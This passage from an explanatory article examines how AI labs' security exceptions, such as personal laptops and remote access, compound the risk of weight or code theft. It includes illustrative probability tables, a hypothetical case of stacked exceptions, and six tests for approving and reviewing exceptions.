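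Two of Anthropic's other plans could limit exceptions indirectly. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. The logs would record what a researcher at home does on the company's systems, but not what else happens on a laptop the company doesn't manage. Anthropic will also publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, even temporary ones. An exception for one researcher's laptop would probably not be noteworthy enough to disclose, but exceptions for 200 laptops might be.

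The protections in OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also concern models more than methods. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework matched RAND levels to what a model could do. Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to stating which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The code's security measures include preventing staff from copying unreleased weights to devices the company doesn't manage, including personal ones. But none of the commitments described here settles whether a researcher may read unpublished training code on her own laptop.

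### How the risk grows with the number of exceptions

A lab may approve each exception because the risk looks small, without ever considering the total. If each of *n* exceptions has an independent yearly chance *p* of leading to a compromise, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Take *p* to be 0.5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Exceptions | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
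|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

At level 3 of the 2024 scale, RAND similarly allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to use an isolated network with direct access, and 20 to make copies.

Keeping exceptions for longer raises the risk in the same way as granting more of them. A lab that keeps 20 exceptions for ten years has a 63 percent chance of at least one compromise, the same as a lab that keeps 200 for one year. Even a lab with only a few exceptions therefore has good reason to give each one an end date.

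However, the number of exceptions is a poor guide to the harm. Suppose 180 of the 200 only let people read their calendars on a personal phone, while the other 20 let people open unpublished code on their own laptops. Ending those 20 would lower the chance of at least one compromise only from 63 to 59 percent, but it would remove most of the possible damage. A lab that wanted its total to look better could instead end the 180 calendar exceptions, but that would prevent little damage.

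The calculation also assumes that one compromise doesn't make another more likely. Researchers use the same tools, so this is often false. The malicious TanStack package reached two OpenAI employees' devices in the same attack.

Suppose instead that half of each device's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a malicious software update that infects every device at once. Each device still has a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent. The chance that at least one of the 200 is compromised in a year falls to about 40 percent, because some of the compromises now happen together. But there is also a 0.25 percent chance that all 200 are compromised in the same year, which would be practically impossible if the risks were independent. Cutting the number of exceptions to 20 would not make a malicious update less likely, although the update would infect fewer devices.

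Shared causes of failure weaken two-person approval the most. An attacker controls both approvers' devices in one year out of 40,000 if the devices fail independently, but in about one year out of 400 with the shared cause. A lab could reduce this risk by giving the second approver a different kind of computer with different software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same idea to sensitive compartments. They would minimise the databases and services these share at level 4, and use different suppliers for the most sensitive compartments at level 5.

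### One person with all three exceptions

A hypothetical professor works three days a week for a lab and two for a university. She does both jobs on her own laptop, at home or on campus. Three people at the lab approved these arrangements separately. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but each relied on a false assumption. The first person let her use her own laptop and assumed she would bring it to the office. The second let her work from home and assumed she had a company laptop. The third agreed to the university post and assumed she would keep the two jobs on separate machines.

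One evening she tries a program a student recommended. It contains an infostealer, which copies the session token for her lab account.

| Control | How it normally helps | Why it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Device check at login | Blocks a stolen token on an unknown computer | The lab doesn't require an enrolled device from her |
| Office-only rule for sensitive requests | Forces a thief to get into the office network | The lab accepts her requests from elsewhere |
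| Alerts for unusual logins | Flags a new place or an odd hour | She regularly uses two networks and works in the evening |
| Inspection or remote wipe | Lets the lab find and remove malware | The laptop is hers and holds university data |
| Notice of a breach | Staff report the problem to the lab | University staff may find it first and not know whom to tell |
| Return of equipment | Removes lab files when she leaves | She keeps the laptop |

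Some controls still work because they operate on the lab's own servers. A thief with her token would still need a second person's approval to reach the weights, and a limit on outgoing data would slow any copying. Neither control protects the training code that she can open without approval.

The risk of holding two exceptions together can be much greater than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her laptop has a 5 percent chance of infection in a year, and that the device check and the office-only rule would each independently stop 90 percent of the thefts that follow. With both controls, the yearly risk of theft is 0.05 percent. Dropping either one raises it to 0.5 percent, and dropping both raises it to 5 percent. The first exception adds 0.45 percentage points and the second adds 4.5, whichever one the lab grants first.

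A lab therefore needs to list its exceptions by person as well as by type, so that whoever approves a person's second exception knows about the first. For this professor, the first step is to replace her laptop with a company machine and have her do all her lab work on it. That would let the lab restore the device check, inspect or wipe the machine whenever it needed to, and take it back when she left. The lab could then save sensitive requests for days when she was in its office. It would still need an agreement with the university to be notified of breaches.

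### Tests for an exception

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set no general test for exceptions, but their level 3 rule on just-in-time access for administrators includes most of the conditions such a test would need. Under that rule, the lab ties each temporary permission to a specific reason, such as a repair ticket, and records how the administrator uses it. A lab can apply the same conditions to any exception and name a person responsible for each one. The table applies these conditions to an engineer who repairs training runs at night and to a researcher who uses her own laptop because she dislikes carrying two.

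| Test | Night repairs | Own laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of the training team | Nobody, although her manager knows |
| Stated need | Chips stand idle until someone restarts the run | Convenience |
| Limited access | Error logs, and restarting approved jobs | Everything she can open at work |
| Expiry date | The next morning | None |
| Logging | The lab records every command | The lab sees logins but not the laptop |
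| Review | A colleague checks the record the next day | None until something goes wrong |

The owner of an exception has to be able to refuse it and be accountable for the result. The researcher's manager may be a poor choice, because he benefits when she works faster and is unlikely to notice a theft. A lab could have a manager confirm the need and someone on the security team own the exception.

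Exceptions work best when they end unless somebody renews them, because a busy owner will leave an exception in place if ending it requires cancelling it. An exception that the lab has renewed every three months for two years is in effect a rule, and the lab should decide openly whether it wants that rule for everyone in the same position.

A review has to compare the record with what the systems allow, because an exception can expire in the record while the login still works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for this check on the lists of people who may enter each compartment, including temporary exceptions. The reviewer should also find out whether the person has used the access. If the engineer hasn't repaired a run from home in six months, she probably doesn't need the permission.

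LastPass, which let senior engineers open their business vaults on home computers, would have failed several of these tests in 2022. Limiting access would by itself have kept its most sensitive credentials off those computers.

Passing all six tests doesn't make an exception acceptable at every level. At level 5, even the night repair has to wait until someone reaches the secure site. At level 3, a researcher whose exception has an excellent reason, a responsible owner and a one-week limit still can't use her own laptop for work on insights, so the lab would have to lend her one.
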